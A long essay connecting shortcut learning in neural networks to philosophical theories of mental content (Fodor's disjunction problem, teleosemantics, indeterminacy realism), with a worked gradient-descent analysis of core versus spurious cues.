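# Shortcut learning and the indeterminacy of what trained networks represent

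## Shortcuts, content and three ways of being unsettled

Shortcut learning happens when a trained system solves its task using a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training, instead of the one its designers intended. An image classifier may identify cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. For engineers, this is a reliability problem. Because the shortcut and the intended feature always or nearly always occurred together in training, it also bears on an older problem in the philosophy of mind, which is what makes an internal state of a physical system about one thing rather than another.

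Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They drew 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the other two. They trained a fully connected network on these images, with every unit feeding every unit of the next layer and one output unit for each shape. It reached 100% accuracy. When they tested it on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance.

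A network that used only location would also be right about half the time. If stars fall evenly over the canvas, half of them land in the quarters where stars appeared in training, and a location rule gets only those right. The same holds for moons. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to associate location with category.

The test suggests that during training the "star" output was about something being in the top right or bottom left, though the designers would say it was about stars. Every training image that fitted one description also fitted the other, and the network was right about all of them on either reading.

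### How training leaves room for a shortcut

A network of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. In training, an algorithm feeds it examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output departs from the label the designers supplied) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the outputs and labels, so a network that gets the labels right by using location has as low a loss as one that uses shape. An agent that acts in an environment, such as a game-playing program, learns instead from reward, a score for what its actions bring about.

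Shape here is the core cue, the input feature the designers wanted the network to use. Location is a spurious cue, an unintended feature that predicts the right answer in training. The two cues are coextensive in the star images, which means they occur in exactly the same training cases. Moving the shapes creates a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs the network was trained on and those it is tested on.

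Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by sorting decision rules according to where they work. Some rules fail even on the training images. For example, "star if there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules overfit, meaning they work on the training images but not on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only under distribution shift. The intended solution works in all three cases.

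Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. This one averaged the results over the whole image, so it could make little use of where a shape was. It scored 100% on both the training and test sets, as intended, but that does not prove it classified the images by shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out that counting white pixels would also solve the task, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The test varied only the position of the shapes, which does not affect the pixel count. Ruling out pixel counting would require varying the size of the shapes.

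Which rule counts as intended is, in their phrase, "in the eye of the beholder". If the designers had wanted a detector of occupied corners, the fully connected network would have succeeded and the convolutional one would have failed, though neither network's weights would be any different. Calling a rule a shortcut means that it departs from what people wanted. Whether the network also got something wrong by a standard of its own is a separate question, and discussing it requires some vocabulary from philosophy.

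### Why correlation does not fix content

Content is what a state is about, or what it represents as being the case. The vehicle is what carries the content, as ink on paper carries the content of a sentence. In a network, the vehicle might be a single unit, a direction in activation space (a pattern of activity across many units) or an output. In most cases it is probably not a single unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical account of when a network carries out a computation, argues that vehicles are generally more abstract than individual neurons or even sets of them.

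A state misrepresents when it is false or inaccurate by the standard its own content sets. The belief that today is sunny is false on a cloudy day, and a state that could not be false on a cloudy day would not be that belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. Philosophers therefore commonly require a theory of content to allow for error. They also want it to assign definite contents to particular states without using notions such as "meaning" or "about" in the explanation. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) lists all three requirements among the accepted constraints on explanations that appeal to representations.

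The obvious first proposal is that a state is about whatever regularly causes it. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives the basic formula, on which a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. Suppose a mental symbol means *horse*, and a cow that looks like a horse causes it to occur. We would like to call this a mistake. But under the formula, anything that can cause the symbol is part of what it means, so the symbol meant *horse or cow* all along and applies correctly to the cow. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error.

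This is the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A natural repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, in good light and at a fair distance. That excludes the cow at night, but it does not explain why the state then means *horse* and not *horse in good light and at a fair distance*, which fits the remaining cases equally well. It also leaves open which link in the causal chain the state represents, because a horse affects the brain only through a pattern on the retina, and that pattern is also present under normal conditions.

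Much the same problem arises in machine learning. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability research, gives the example of an activation vector for horses that also fires for a cow at night. On a correlational theory, the vector would mean "horse, or cow at night", so it would never be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same objection to a popular claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for that claim consists of measurements showing that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren argue that these measurements cannot explain why an internal state has one content rather than another.

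Correlation fails in two ways as an account of what the star network's output means. Across the training images, the "star" output correlates perfectly with both star shapes and occupied corners, so correlation doesn't distinguish the two. Across all the images, including the shifted ones, the output correlates only with occupied corners, if the network really does follow location. This removes the ambiguity, but it also means that labelling a moon in the top right corner "star" is no longer an error, because the output now means that the corner is occupied. The horse example has only the second problem, because horses and cows set off the symbol on different occasions, whereas shape and location were both present every time the star network learned.

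One reader of the dialogue proposed to explain error through prediction. On this proposal, a "horse" state caused by a cow is mistaken if it leads the system to expect a horse when someone turns on a light, and the light shows a cow. This is reasonable for systems that make further predictions, but the star classifier only outputs "star", so it has no later prediction that could turn out to be false. Other theories explain content by a state's history, above all teleosemantic theories, which tie content to functions that the state acquired through selection or learning.

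### Three claims that sound alike

Researchers and philosophers say that in cases like this one, training did not settle what the network learned. That can mean at least three things.

"Unsettled" can mean that an observer cannot tell which rule the network uses. An engineer who has seen only the 100% score on images with the shapes in their usual corners has evidence that fits a shape rule, a location rule and a pixel-counting rule. This is underdetermination, a limit on what somebody knows. More evidence removes it, or at least reduces it. For example, the engineer could move the shapes, change their size or trace the computation inside the network.

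It can also mean that the training procedure could have produced a different network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their notation, a predictor *f* has a risk R_P(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], its average loss ℓ over inputs X and labels Y from the training distribution P. Underspecification becomes a problem when some predictors with near-minimal risk behave quite differently from one another once P changes. In the star task, if the loss counts wrong answers, the shape rule and the location rule both have a risk of 0 under P. If the shapes are then scattered evenly, the shape rule's risk stays at 0 but the location rule's rises to one half.

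D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the training data require a spurious cue. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious ones. The ink may reflect judgments based on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it. The star task does not require a spurious cue, because shape alone is enough for a perfect score.

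D'Amour and colleagues hold the model's design and the data fixed and vary an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, so the comparison between the fully connected and the convolutional network is not quite a case of underspecification in their sense. They report that procedures identical except for the seed can produce predictors with distinct shortcuts. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the researchers behind the star example, claims that there is "no reason to expect" a network to favour shape or location. This is too strong, because the architecture may give a very good reason even when the data give none, as the convolutional network shows.

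Indeterminacy of content is a different kind of claim. It holds that there is no fact about which of several contents a state has, however much an observer knows. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended a similar thesis about language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his thesis implies that nothing objective in the world decides which of several translations is right. More experiments wouldn't help, because there is no further fact to find. The term can mislead, because some machine-learning papers, such as *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), use "model indeterminacy" for what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, and make no claim about meaning.

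A network's content can be definite even when underdetermination and underspecification both hold. Suppose someone trains the fully connected star network with many seeds, and some runs yield a shape rule and others a location rule. (Geirhos and colleagues report no such series.) The training procedure is then underspecified. Underdetermination holds too, because an engineer who sees only one network's training score cannot tell which rule that network follows. Yet the network follows only one of the rules. If content is determined by the cue that drives the output, the network has a definite content that the engineer hasn't discovered.

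Content can be indeterminate even when the mechanism is fully known, so the independence also holds in this direction. Suppose every seed yields the same location rule, and the engineer knows every weight and every step of the computation. The mechanism is then fully determined and the procedure is reliable, but this doesn't settle whether the network, shown a moon in the top right corner, falsely represents a star or truly represents an occupied corner. Answering "an occupied corner, since location drives the output" assumes that content follows the operative cue. That assumption is a theory of content, not an observation about the network, and as already noted, it makes the error disappear. If no better theory favours either answer, the content is indeterminate.

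On a more sceptical view, it is a mistake to ask whether the network represents stars or corners, because its states have no such fine-grained content. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that nothing in the nature of deep networks gives good reason to think that they encode detailed representational models of their targets. This view differs from indeterminacy, on which a state has some content but nothing determines which content it is.

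### Outputs, features and goals

How much of this applies depends on what is supposed to carry the content. A classifier's output is the easiest candidate to observe, but in one respect it is the least revealing, because people have already given it a meaning. The star unit means *star* by convention, just as a red octagon means *stop*. Everyone can accept that, by this convention, the fully connected network was wrong on 49% of the shifted images. The philosopher in the dialogue on misrepresentation similarly says that a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat misrepresents it only by a standard that we bring. The dispute is about whether the output also has a content that comes from training. The same dispute arises over Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird.

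A network's designers don't label its internal features. Researchers assign a feature its content afterwards, usually by finding out which inputs activate it, so they face the disjunction problem. If a feature really did represent horses and sometimes fired wrongly, researchers looking for features that fire only when horses are present would miss it, or would describe it as a mixture of horses and dark cows. The causal-abstraction analysis offers a more hopeful case, in which a network nearly, but not perfectly, carries out a computation that checks whether two shapes are the same. When the network gives a wrong label, one can say that the relevant part of it misrepresented the shapes as the same, and that this helps to explain the wrong answer. This counts as an error because of the role the state plays in the whole computation, a role the star output lacks because it comes at the very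 end.

An agent's goal differs again, because goals are satisfied or frustrated, whereas beliefs are true or false. In the platform game CoinRun, the rewarded coin was always at the far right during training. If the coin is then moved and the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, the agent has not obviously made a mistake about anything, since reaching the wall may have been its goal.

When two cues stop occurring together and a network follows the wrong one, its output, feature or goal may have had a definite content all along. The failure is then either an error about that content or the correct use of a narrower one. Alternatively, training may have left no fact about which cue the output, feature or goal was about.

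## How a learning history is supposed to fix content

A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin even when damage prevents it from secreting any. On the usual view, called etiological, it has this function because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands because they secreted melatonin. Teleosemantic theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, explain content in the same way. Unlike a state that is about whatever sets it off, a state with this kind of content can be wrong, because it can be about something it fails to track.

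Selection can also happen within a single lifetime. An animal that repeats behaviour that brought it food, and drops behaviour that did not, has kept some of its behaviour because of the effects, and many teleosemantic theories count this as a source of functions. It is hard to say which function this history confers when several features were present on every occasion that shaped the behaviour.

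### Dretske's account of recruitment

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and, under suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Indication cannot be mistaken, since R does not indicate C if C is absent. Dretske therefore proposed that R represents C when R has the function of indicating C. A state with that function misrepresents if it occurs when C is absent.

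In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a state can acquire such a function within one animal's lifetime. Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a lever, but only while a tone is sounding. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already indicates the tone but doesn't influence pressing. When the rat presses during the tone, the food it gets strengthens the link between that state and pressing, because the state indicates the tone. A state that came on at random would have preceded food too rarely to gain control of pressing. Once learning has given the tone-indicating state this control, its function is to indicate the tone. If a disturbance in the brain later activates the state when there is no tone, the rat presses the lever and the state misrepresents the tone as sounding.

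To explain how content could matter to behaviour, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. When a visitor rings a doorbell, pressing the button is the triggering cause, which makes the bell ring at that moment. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why the button rings a bell rather than opening a garage door. Similarly, the tone triggers the rat's press by way of the brain state, and the training explains why that brain state leads to pressing. What the state indicated during training is part of the structuring cause. When the rat presses, only the state's physical properties act on its muscles, but they have this effect because of what the state had indicated.

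But a state always indicates more than one thing. Dretske's example was a bacterium that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. It carries tiny magnets that pull it toward magnetic north, which in its native ocean takes it down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. The magnets have misled the bacterium if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favored magnets that indicated both, because they indicated oxygen-free conditions only by indicating the field.

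In 1986 Dretske's answer to this was learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signals that its state could be about, so the distant thing is the only constant. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, on this account, innate perceptual systems would apparently be unable to misrepresent anything. Dretske seems to have dropped the learning requirement by 1988, though he still held that content can explain behaviour only if learning is involved. Even if the answer works, it only separates near from far links in a causal chain, not two features of the same object.

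### Fodor's objection

*Rana pipiens* frogs shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are often flies, which the frogs eat, but a passing BB pellet can trigger the same response. Seeing the object produces a state in the frog's visual system that causes the strike, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents.

Jerry Fodor used the frog in 1990 to argue that a history of selection cannot fix content. For the sake of argument, he made the unrealistic assumption that in the frog's environment all flies were small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things were flies.

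1. The state is about whatever the frog's detector has the function of detecting.
2. The detector's function depends on what explains its success in the selecting environment.
3. In that environment, flies and small, dark, moving things were the same objects.
4. So every successful snap at a fly was also a successful snap at a small, dark, moving thing, and the history explains the success equally well under either description.
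5. So the history does not determine whether the state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things.

We could choose one description, but the content would then depend on our choice, and a naturalistic theory is supposed to explain content without relying on our choices. The description also determines whether the state is true. When a pellet moves past, the state is false if it means *fly* but true if it means *small, dark, moving thing*.

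Fodor concludes that the content itself is indeterminate, not merely that the evidence fails to settle it. Even a complete record of every meal that every ancestral frog ate would fit both descriptions. The questionable step is from 3, the claim that two features always occurred together, to 4, the claim that they explain the success equally well.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated what is wrong with that step with a child's toy. A closed tube contains several levels, and the holes in each level are smaller than those in the level above. The balls inside come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls get through. Colour has no effect, even though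 it corresponds perfectly to size.

Shea (2018) gives a reply of this kind to Fodor in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Selection is a causal process, and we cannot in general swap one property for another in a causal explanation just because the two always occur together. Frogs survived because the things they caught were nutritious, not because those things were small and black. Shea concludes that *little black thing* is not a candidate for what the frog's catching mechanism is meant to catch.

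This defeats the argument as Fodor stated it, but it does not yield a single content. In Sober's toy, only size affects which balls fall through. In the frog's case, several properties matter: the object's size, darkness and movement first set off the detector, and its nutrients then kept the frog alive. The detector would not have spread if the object had lacked either the properties that set it off or the nutrients.

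The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate problem and illustrates it with a population of antelopes. An altered form of haemoglobin let the antelopes take up more oxygen, so they could move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health. There was selection for all of these effects. The problem would remain if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond were inedible, so it does not depend on Fodor's unrealistic assumption.

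So Sober's distinction rules out features that merely accompanied the useful ones, but it does not choose between features that each contributed. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also denies that the distinction can solve the problem. Shea replies by asking what the catch did for the frog, which rules out *little black thing*. But if we ask instead what the detector responds to, smallness and blackness do have a causal role.

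### Choosing among features that coincide

Ruth Millikan explains a representation's content through its consumer, the part of a system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger, so the slap must correspond to danger for diving to help them in the way it helped their ancestors. On Millikan's theory, that makes danger the content. The slap only needs to have accompanied danger often enough for diving to have been worthwhile, even if it was not a reliable sign of danger.

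The consumer in the frog is the mechanism that strikes at prey, and its function is to get food. The strike succeeds as it did in the past only if there is food where the tongue lands. Millikan therefore assigns the state the content *there is frog food here*, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Karen Neander objected that this reasoning sets no limit on what the content includes. An infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow standing beside it. If content includes everything that success required, the frog's state means something like *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking such conditions only if something reaching its eyes carried information about them, and nothing does. Manolo Martínez has disputed this reply, so it is uncertain whether Millikan's theory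 can avoid assigning such contents.

On Neander's own theory, a visual system has the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states, and each state represents the cause it is supposed to respond to. A frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had. The content is therefore *something small, dark and moving*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. Neander thought it strange to say that a healthy frog is mistaken when its visual system is working as selection shaped it to work. Errors are still possible on this theory, since frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

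Neander's theory has the opposite difficulty from Millikan's, because the pattern of light on the retina also causes the frog's state and is a closer cause than the object. Neander answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Several critics doubt that this answer can rescue the theory.

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the two approaches assign different contents. A mutation gives imaginary creatures called kimus a brain state that red things trigger, and they enjoy being in that state. They climb hills to see red, which happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. The mutation spreads only because it helps kimus avoid snorfs. Millikan's theory implies that the state means *there are no snorfs in that direction*, while Neander's implies that it means *red*. Pietroski favors *red*, because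 a kimu would happily walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorfs. Shea gives intuitions about such cases little weight and accepts the snorf-free direction as the content, at least for kimus with very simple minds. I doubt the example settles the disagreement, since both sides can predict that the kimu would walk to the flag.

Theories that rely on covariation, the tendency of a state and a condition to occur together, let us put numbers on the disagreement. Martínez pointed out that the two kinds of content do well on different measures. Given that the frog's state R has occurred, a small, dark, moving thing is more likely to be present than food is:

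P(small, dark, moving thing | R) > P(food | R).

A state that means *small, dark, moving thing* will therefore be true more often than one that means *food*, but a true state is more useful to the frog, on average, if it means *food*. We can use the statistics to calculate how often a state is true and how useful it is when true, but they don't provide a reason to maximise one at the expense of the other.

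On Martínez's own theory, a mechanism has the function of indicating a property if its activity made that property more likely in enough of the animal's ancestors, if this helped them, and if neither fact was an accident. Being small, being edible and having a certain kind of DNA all pass this test, and the theory does not choose between them. Martínez looks for whatever keeps these properties together in nature, and takes the content to be the natural kind that unites them with the fewest other properties. For the frog, that kind is *fly*. Artiga objects that patterns of light on the retina pass the same test, so they would have to be part of the kind too. A property such as redness, which animals can presumably represent, may not belong to any kind of this sort.

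Artiga's explanation-based theory combines Millikan's approach with Martínez's. It first uses the consumer's needs to rule out the patterns on the retina. This leaves a set of properties that helped to explain the consumer's success, and the content is the one that best explains why the others occur together. One way to find it is to count how many of the others each property explains and choose the property with the highest count.

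Artiga applies this to dragonflies, which have neurons that fire at small targets moving in a particular direction. Dragonflies catch their prey about 95% of the time. Suppose they eat only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, has wings and is nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it has wings or is nutritious. The neurons therefore represent mosquitoes, and the frog's state represents flies by the same reasoning.

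Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and being an aphid does not explain why anything is a mosquito. For them, Artiga accepts a disjunctive content like *aphid or mosquito or leafhopper*. This disjunction is less damaging than those that undermined the simple causal theory, because it lists only prey that contributed to the dragonflies' success. It excludes pellets, so the state can still be wrong.

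Shea's theory starts from task functions. Leaving aside deliberate design, a task function is an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. Internal states help to produce the outcome because they correlate with things in the world. The correlation that most directly explains the success determines a state's content. The frog's state correlates with a pattern on its retina, but that correlation helps to explain how the frog catches flies only because the pattern correlates with a fly. The state's correlation with the fly's location explains the success more directly, so on this theory the state represents the fly's location.

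Shea thinks a frog can represent flies even if it can't tell them from other small, dark things. He also thinks *object worth eating* is too broad, because frogs have other internal states for other kinds of prey. But he finds no reason to choose between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, so he says only that the state represents something "flyish" at a certain place.

He gets a more definite answer for the system that animals and people use to compare quantities, because its learning history was more varied. The system's states correlate with the number of objects in a collection and, to some extent, with their total surface area. But across many different kinds of object, choosing the larger number is what brought the reward, so the states represent number.

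### Accepting more than one content

These philosophers agree about how the frog behaves and, in outline, how it evolved, but they disagree about which part of that history gives the state its content. They cannot even agree on what a successful theory ought to say about the frog. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) argues that the best explanation for this disagreement is that the frog's state really is indeterminate, so there is no single right answer. He calls this view indeterminacy realism.

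On Bergman's version, the state has several contents at once. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. Each of these conditions had to hold for its ancestors to succeed fully, so each sets a standard for the state. Pellets and distant helicopters set no such standard, because the ancestors' success did not depend on them. The argument from disagreement is not conclusive, because philosophers may be using the word "content" for different purposes, some to explain why the frog's behaviour succeeds and others to explain how its vision works. Bergman grants this, but replies that we lose nothing by applying the word to all the properties they have picked out.

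In 2021 Bergman supported the view by comparing this indeterminacy with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but "bald" is still a useful word, and it is plainly wrong to apply it to someone with a full head of hair. Saul Kripke had described a much worse indeterminacy, in which any future use of a word can be made to fit its past use, so nothing would ever count as a mistake. Bergman argued that the frog's state is more like "bald", because the state's possible contents form a limited range.

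In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) no longer relies on this comparison. The frog's state definitely meets the conditions for having each of several contents, whereas it is unclear whether the word "tall" meets the condition for meaning "at least 180.0 cm", or the condition for any other exact height. Bergman now thinks that these are probably different phenomena, and that indeterminacy realism has to be defended on its own merits. He proposes to judge it by two conditions that any theory of content should satisfy.

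The first is theoretical adequacy, which means that content must be able to do the jobs we want it for. Bergman lists three. Content sets a standard that a state can fail to meet, makes sense of the behaviour the state produces, and picks out something the state carries information about. He argues that several contents can do these jobs together. *Insect* makes better sense of the frog's strike, and *speck* better describes what its state reliably indicates. A snap at a pellet is then correct in one respect and mistaken in another. Because philosophers usually think of truth as all or nothing, Bergman has to loosen the connection between representing correctly and being true.

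The second condition is extensional adequacy, which means that a theory should account for the contents people attribute before they have any theory. Bergman thinks his view does well with the frog, about which people's judgments differ. Human beliefs are harder, because almost everyone agrees that the belief that it is raining has one content, apart from any vagueness. He answers that beliefs draw on many sources of evidence and combine with other beliefs to guide many kinds of action, which leaves only one condition that every use of the belief requires. He admits that this argument is incomplete. He also leaves open what to do about *there is such-and-such an image on the retina*, which his basic theory allows as a content but most theorists find highly implausible.

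Artiga is less willing to accept indeterminacy even in simple animals. Scientists and ordinary speakers assume that these animals' representations have definite contents, and if a dragonfly's neurons lack them, many unconscious states in the human brain probably do too. This is a reason to prefer a theory that assigns definite contents, but it does not show that such a theory exists.

### What is different about learning

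Bergman also imagines a frog that learns. It finds pellets unpleasant to swallow and stops reacting to small, dark, moving things that follow the pop of a BB gun. If its state had always meant *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog would now be missing things it should register, and learning would have made it worse at representing its surroundings. It is more natural to say that the state was always about flies or food, and that the frog has become better at recognising them. Bergman concedes that the content may instead have changed along with the triggers. Still, an animal's self-correction provides a kind of evidence that a frog with fixed reactions cannot, and Cameron Buckner has made such correction central to a forward-looking theory of content.

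Learning can also create functions that evolution did not supply. On Shea's account, feedback stabilises behaviour directly, whether or not the behaviour has an evolutionary benefit. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain has acquired a new function, even though pressing does nothing for its survival. A single episode of learning is sometimes enough to create a function. An association that has not yet affected behaviour has had no such feedback, so it has only the very general function of tracking something useful that goes with a pattern in the input.

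The frog's detector evolved over many generations, and nobody observed the process. The learning episodes that shape a laboratory animal are comparatively few and recent, and an experimenter can record them all. As Shea points out, the experimenter also designs the reward schedule, so we can know what the reward depended on.

In one experiment that Shea describes, people gained 100 points for touching a green circle on a screen and lost 100 for touching a red circle that partly overlapped it. A monkey could be given a version in which it gets juice for touching the green circle, which is always on the right, so that colour and side always go together. If the apparatus releases juice when it detects green at the point of contact, there has been selection for touching green, in Sober's sense, even though every rewarded touch was also on the right. We still can't tell from this which feature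 the monkey used to find the circle.

The inquiry would have to stop there with a frog's ancestors, but an experimenter can still test the trained monkey. Swapping the circles and seeing where it reaches shows which cue controls its reaching. She can also train new monkeys with the green circle sometimes on the left, so that only colour predicts the juice. This shows what a different history produces, but it cannot change the first monkey's history.

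Suppose the first monkey reaches to the right and touches red. On a theory like Neander's, its state was about the right-hand side, because training can only have reinforced a sensitivity the monkey had. On a theory like Millikan's, the state was about the green circle or the juice, because reaching needed that to succeed, so the monkey has made an error. Artiga's test does not help much, since green and right went together only because the experimenter arranged it, and neither explains the other. Separating the cues shows what the monkey was using and what it was rewarded for, but the theories still differ on which of these its state represented.

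## What gradient descent does with two cues that predict equally well

Fodor argued that when two features always occur together, a history of success fits both equally well. A trained network's history is a sequence of weight changes, and in a small enough case we can write them all down.

A simple example is a classifier that predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from two inputs. The first input is the core cue, x₁ = y. The second is the spurious cue, x₂ = a·y, where a is a positive number. Both cues predict the label perfectly and differ only in size. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

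A common choice of loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)). The product ys is the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and the loss shrinks as it grows. On every training example the margin is

m = w₁ + a·w₂.

The training loss depends on the weights only through this sum. With a = 2, the three classifiers below have the same loss but differ on the conflict input (1, −2), where the core cue indicates +1 and the spurious cue indicates −1.

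| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margin on every training example | Score on the conflict input |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | −5 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | −3 |

As far as the loss goes, Fodor is right: a complete record of it would not distinguish the first classifier from the second. But gradient descent changes the weights by a definite rule, which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here each update is

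Δw = η · 1/(1 + e^m) · (1, a),

where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps. The fraction shrinks as the margin grows, but the direction is always (1, a). If the weights start at zero, they always equal c·(1, a) for some positive c. Of the three classifiers in the table, training from zero can produce only the last.

On the conflict input (1, −a), this classifier's score is c(1 − a²). If a = 0.5, the score is 0.75c and the classifier follows the core cue. If a = 2, the score is −3c and it follows the spurious cue. If a = 1, the score is 0 and it picks neither class. The a is squared because a larger input makes its own weight grow faster, and that weight then multiplies the larger input.

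In practice, weights usually start at small random values. If a differs from 1, c eventually grows enough to outweigh them. If a = 1, the score on the conflict input stays at its initial value, so the random start alone determines which cue the classifier follows. This is one simple way two random seeds can produce different networks.

### A few counterexamples

Suppose a is still 2 and the core cue is always right, but the spurious cue points the wrong way in 5% of the training examples. The first update from zero averages over all the examples, so it moves the weights along (1, 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2) = (1, 1.8). After this update, the classifier gets every counterexample wrong.

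As training continues, the ordinary examples gain large margins and contribute less to each update, while the counterexamples still have a high loss. With a learning rate of 1 and the whole data set in each update, the spurious weight rises until the sixth update and then slowly falls. From the 22nd update on, the classifier labels the counterexamples correctly. The spurious weight settles near ln(19)/4 (about 0.74), where the gradients from the two groups of examples cancel. The core weight grows without limit, so the direction of the weights tends to (1, 0).

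This limit is an instance of a general result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the data without error, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for weights of a fixed length. In the example with counterexamples, the smallest margin is w₁ − 2|w₂|, which is largest at (1, 0) for weights of length 1. Without counterexamples, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). A single counterexample in a million would be enough to change the limit from (1, 2) to (1, 0).

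However, training may take many updates to get close to the limit. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the rate of convergence as 1/log(t), where t is the number of updates. In the example, the core weight is only about 13 after a million updates. With the same data and starting weights, the classifier follows the spurious cue on conflict inputs if training stops after 10 updates and the core cue if it stops after 30.

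*Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended the theorem from linear classifiers to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They also found that margins in image classifiers kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

However, a few counterexamples and long training often don't cure a shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from the same arrangement of two cues, in which a maximum-margin classifier should ignore the spurious one, and ask why such classifiers rely on spurious cues in practice. They divided images of handwritten digits into two classes and added one extra input that could take two values, like a background colour. A linear classifier could separate the classes without it. Yet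 the more often the extra input agreed with the class in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did when they reversed the relation at test time.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show how this can happen. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a perfect core cue, a spurious cue ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, it got every training example right, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. Its accuracy was below 40% on data where the spurious cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

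The classifier had fitted most of the training examples with the spurious cue and the rest with their noise. With so many noise inputs, each counterexample has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can use that pattern to correct its answer with little effect on other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that under such conditions the maximum-margin solution itself gives more influence to the spurious cue. The two-input example has no noise to memorise, so the classifier can fit the counterexamples only by using the core cue.

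### Predictivity and availability

In the example, the number a does not affect how well the spurious cue predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability for networks in general. Predictivity is the probability that the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input and use it.

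To vary the two independently, they generated data from two hidden quantities, a core cue and a shortcut cue, and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. They changed availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a cue by a constant, like a in the example. Nesting passes a cue through layers of a random network, so a trained network has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

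They then measured how much more closely a network's answers agreed with the shortcut cue than with the core cue, and subtracted the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier. They subtracted it because the optimal classifier may also use the shortcut cue when neither cue is perfect. The result, called the shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1.

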